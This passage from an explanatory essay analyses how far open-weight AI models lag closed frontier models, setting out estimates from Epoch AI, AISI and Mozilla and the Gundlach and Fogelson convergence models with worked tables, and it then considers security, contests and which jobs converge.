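| Models that run on one gaming graphics card (August 2025) | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |

The estimate for home computers is more than a year old. Epoch AI based it on a graphics card that cost less than $2,500, and warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Home models have kept improving since then. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) found that the best open model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's memory had not increased.

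Open models' lag behind closed models shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average rose to four months, from three for the period from 2023 to October 2025. AISI's estimate was 6–10 months through most of 2025, then fell to 4–7. In Raschka's data, the lag on release day was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. That would be surprising, and Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified.

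### What a lag in months leaves out

The companies behind the leading open models are not small developers. Amazon is a hyperscaler, and KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 2,000% between its stock-market listing in January and late June. Even an efficient follower needs a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $9 million, not counting experiments. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier and may have used 11 times as much compute.

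Groups that train their own models for less are much further behind. Nanochat was about seven years behind OpenAI when it passed GPT-2's score, and Covenant-72B was nearly three years behind Meta when it matched Llama 2 70B. A small developer can instead download Kimi and be a few months behind, but only while Moonshot keeps giving its models away.

The measured lags may also be too short. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and OpenAI's customers couldn't use the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because open models' developers tune them more to the public ones. AISI's tests probably overstate the lag slightly, because its researchers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

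A single figure also hides large differences between skills. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 led at building web pages but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points at professional office work, which means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. The companies that make the models ran most of the tests in this comparison. Comparing models over many years is also difficult because benchmarks stop being useful once every good model scores close to 100%. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divided the years since 2022 into eras and looked at the benchmarks that mattered in each.

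The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. The 4.4-month lag that Mozilla reports means that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind would manage about 7 hours. If closed models reached 120 hours at the same rate of progress and the lag stayed the same, open ones would manage 69 hours, and the gap would have grown from 5 hours to 51.

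### A model in which the gap closes

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the frontier, because each extra dollar spent on a large model improves it less than the one before. The paper compares two hypothetical developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The small developer spends the same amount on a model every year, while the frontier developer multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.

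Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. If better algorithms count as extra compute, the small developer's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year, and the frontier developer's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold.

Both also follow the Chinchilla curve, on which the excess loss is 1070 · *C*^(−0.155). Let *g* be the shared growth of 3.92, *s* the growth in spending of 3.57, α the exponent of 0.155 and *C*₀ the starting compute. After *t* years, the small developer's loss is higher by

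1070 · *C*₀^(−α) · (*g*^(−α*t*) − (*gs*)^(−α*t*)).

The irreducible loss cancels out because it is the same for both. Putting in the numbers gives:

| Years | Frontier budget | Small developer's excess loss | Frontier developer's excess loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
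| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Each year the small developer removes about 19% of its excess loss and the frontier developer removes about 34%. They start level, so the frontier developer pulls ahead. Once it has only about half as much excess loss left as the small developer, removing 34% of it brings no more improvement than the small developer gets from its 19%. The gap then starts to close. This happens after

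*t* = ln(ln(*gs*) / ln *g*) / (α ln *s*)

years, or about 3.3. With an exponent of 0.057, which comes from Kaplan's team, it takes about nine years.

The time until the lead peaks is counted from the last year when the small developer's budget was enough for a frontier model. For a developer with GPT-2's budget, that year was 2019, so the frontier's lead over that developer should peak around 2022 with the larger exponent, or around 2028 with the smaller one.

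People who only run models should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that, with efficiency gains included, a user can run a model nine times larger every year at the same price per token. By the Chinchilla rule, training a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute, so users can soon run models as large as the best ones. This still requires someone to train those models and let other people use them.

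The evidence supports the claim about users better than the claim about developers. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best score at any price, and found that the gap had narrowed considerably. To compare training budgets, they had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute, and only the makers of open models publish parameter counts. The results were inconclusive, but they suggested that the performance gap between small and large training budgets was constant or growing.

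It's also unclear when a gap becomes too small to matter. The paper gives a formula for how much text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5% risk of error, the observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss. That is 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 220, or half a page, after 20 years, where the table ends. A person would need much more text than the ideal observer.

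As the gap shrinks, the ratio between the two excess losses grows. After ten years the gap is only 0.09, but the small developer's excess loss is seven times the frontier developer's. If avoidable mistakes are proportional to excess loss, the small developer's model makes seven times as many.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

In the 2026 sequel, Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three authors of the first paper, show that the answer depends on how people measure performance. Let *P*(*C*) be performance with effective compute *C*, and suppose that more compute never makes it worse. One developer's compute grows by a factor of *a* each year and the other's by a larger factor, *b*. The question is whether the gap,

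*P*(*b*^*t* · *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* · *C*₀),

shrinks to zero as the years pass.

If performance is measured on a scale with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score, the largest developers' lead always shrinks eventually. Their competitors approach the same limit, only later.

If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C* (the proof also requires the curve to be reasonably regular). The logarithms of the two developers' compute grow by ln *a* and ln *b* each year, so the difference between them keeps widening. But their ratio approaches ln *b* / ln *a*, which is 1.93 for growth rates of 3.92 and 14. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.66, so a measure that grows like log log *C* leaves a permanent gap of fixed size.

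Growth of that kind is extremely slow. Performance rises by the same amount each time compute is squared, as from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ FLOP and then from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰. Most open-ended measures that researchers use grow much faster. The Capabilities Index rises roughly in proportion to log *C*, so in this model the frontier developer's lead on it grows by the same number of points every year.

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agent. One checks the agent's work regularly, perhaps after every few hours' worth, and wants each piece to be right. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, provided the agent succeeds often enough.

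Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. For a task of ten steps, cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate from 90% to 99%, and further cuts can add at most one more percentage point. The longest task that the agent completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. The same cut in ε raises this length from 69 steps to 693, and another tenfold cut would raise it to 6,900.

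The team also applied this to METR's data, in which frontier models' task length doubles about every seven months. They imagined a developer who was level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and has spent the same amount on each model since. By their estimate, this developer moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these results:

| | One-hour tasks completed, frontier | One-hour tasks completed, fixed budget | Task length at 50% success, frontier | Task length at 50% success, fixed budget |
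|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Start of 2027 | 87% | 53% | 9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Start of 2030 | 99% | 86% | 320 hours | 8 hours |
| Start of 2035 | almost 100% | 99% | 121,000 hours | 220 hours |

For the engineer who wants one-hour tasks done correctly, the difference between the two models almost disappears by 2035. For the other engineer, the frontier model can by then do about 60 years of a person's work, while the cheaper one can do about five weeks. Fogelson and colleagues call these results stylised estimates rather than forecasts. Real frontier models are already ahead of this trend. A fixed budget at GPT-4's level is also more than $100 million, far more than any small developer can afford.

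Improving a skill can stop helping for one purpose and still help for another. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a faster computer adds almost nothing to a program's chance of beating a person. It can still decide a game between two programs.

Accuracy can also matter well beyond 99%. A bank that checks 10 million payments a day makes 100,000 mistakes at 99% accuracy and 1,000 at 99.99%. If mistakes fall in proportion to excess loss, the Chinchilla exponent implies that a tenfold cut in mistakes takes about 3 million times as much effective compute. At the growth rates above, the frontier developer reaches that level in less than six years and the small developer in about 11.

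### How much depends on the assumptions

In this model, the small developer catches up only because it benefits from everyone's progress. The assumed 2.8-fold annual gain from algorithms comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate, which Whitfill's objection has put in doubt.

GPT-2 provides a rough check. The cost of matching it fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year from better chips, algorithms and data together, whereas the model assumes 3.92-fold. This covers only one level of performance, but it suggests that small developers gain more slowly than the model assumes. The next table shows how the result changes with this rate and with two other assumptions:

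| Assumption | Gap is widest after | Widest gap | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3 years | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Shared progress is 2.5-fold a year | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Small developer gets cheaper chips but no better algorithms | 5.8 years | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Frontier spending grows 2.4-fold a year | 3.6 years | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The case in which small developers get no better algorithms is extreme, but they do miss some of the progress, because companies keep some methods secret and some published methods help mainly at large scale. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the gap on a measure with a ceiling still closes eventually, as long as small developers get some share of the progress. That could take a very long time, since a gap of 0.30 after 20 years is wider than the gap ever gets in the original model. Distillation narrows the gap by letting followers learn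 directly from the leaders' models.

Frontier spending can't keep growing at the assumed rate. After 20 years the frontier developer would be spending $114 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, on one model. The 2.4-fold growth in the last row is the measured yearly growth in the cost of the most expensive training runs. Hyperscalers' total capital spending has grown more slowly still. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that it had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, or grown a little over 1.5-fold a year.

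If frontier spending stopped growing, both developers' compute would grow at the same rate. The gap would still close on measures with a ceiling, and the lead on the Capabilities Index would stay constant instead of growing. The leaders can keep raising their spending only if their revenue also rises, so Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue an especially important measure of AI capabilities.

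Gundlach and colleagues also assume that progress means getting better at predicting a fixed body of human text. Those predictions can only get so good, which is why the followers catch up. Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills that the text doesn't contain, and the goal then changes whenever a developer adds new tasks. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result holds in that case.

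User feedback could become one source of new skills. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. That would add to the advantage a popular model already gets from its users' conversations. The maker of an open model, by contrast, may never see how people use the copies they download.

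### When being slightly better wins

Some rewards depend only on who ranks first. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. In their framework, the frontier model always keeps some advantage over the cheaper one, so it could win every such contract even as the gap shrinks towards zero.

A weaker model can outscore a better one by chance, but this becomes less likely as the test gets longer. Suppose one model gets 99.4% of tasks right and another gets 99.0%, a difference few customers would notice in everyday use. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the better model would win about 84% of the time, counting ties as half a win. On a test of 10,000 tasks, it would win about 99.9% of the time.

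In games, a small advantage in skill can also become a large advantage in results, because each side looks for positions that the other handles badly. Gundlach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a player whose compute grows exponentially faster than its opponent's could keep extending its lead. They also cite evidence that returns diminish as players approach perfect play, so the lead may not grow forever.

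Computer security is a contest of this kind, with much higher stakes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker can use any model that produces a working attack before the update arrives, even if better models exist.

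Defenders with a better model can look for flaws before attackers have the tools to find them, so AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. By its figures, anyone will be able to download a model with abilities like those of today's best closed models, but without the same safeguards, in four to seven months. Defenders benefit from this lead if companies repair their software in that time, but very little if installing the repairs takes a year.

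### Which jobs are which

Most everyday requests can only be answered so well. A tenant who asks a housing charity about a deposit needs a correct, clear answer, and a model ten times better can't make it much more correct. The same is true of transcribing a meeting, sorting complaints or translating a letter. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that run on local machines with a frontier model on everyday questions. The best local model did at least as well as the frontier model on 23.2% of the questions in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025, as reported in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (Tunguz, 2026).

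Tunguz, a venture capitalist, gives a figure of 89% for 2026, but that assumes a local model sends each question to whichever other local model suits it best, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures, which are for a single model. Still, the rise from 2023 to 2025 is what we would expect for jobs of this kind if the convergence argument is right.

A developer is therefore unlikely to stay ahead by selling a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI argues that a company that stops improving its models will soon compete with models its customers can run on home computers. Interconnects expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation, where a business needs the same step done cheaply thousands of times.

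For long projects, there is no obvious limit to how much software a company would like an agent to write without supervision, or how hard a research problem it would like solved. According to Interconnects, closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make each task much cheaper once they can do it. A small developer can build a good business on tasks that have recently become cheap, but it will usually be late to new ones.

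Many jobs include both tasks that only need to be done well enough and tasks where the aim is to beat an opponent. A lawyer needs a contract summary that is accurate enough, and models of many sizes will be able to write one. In a lawsuit, the same lawyer faces an opponent, and a slightly better argument may decide the case.

The distinction also affects what governments can achieve by limiting a rival country's access to chips. Fogelson and colleagues argue that where performance has a ceiling, such limits only delay the rival, provided it still benefits from better chips and algorithms. Where performance has no ceiling, the limits can keep the rival behind for as long as they last. Some dangerous abilities have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous substance, a better model adds little to the harm already possible. If small developers' effective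 compute keeps growing, many of them may eventually build a model that crosses that threshold.
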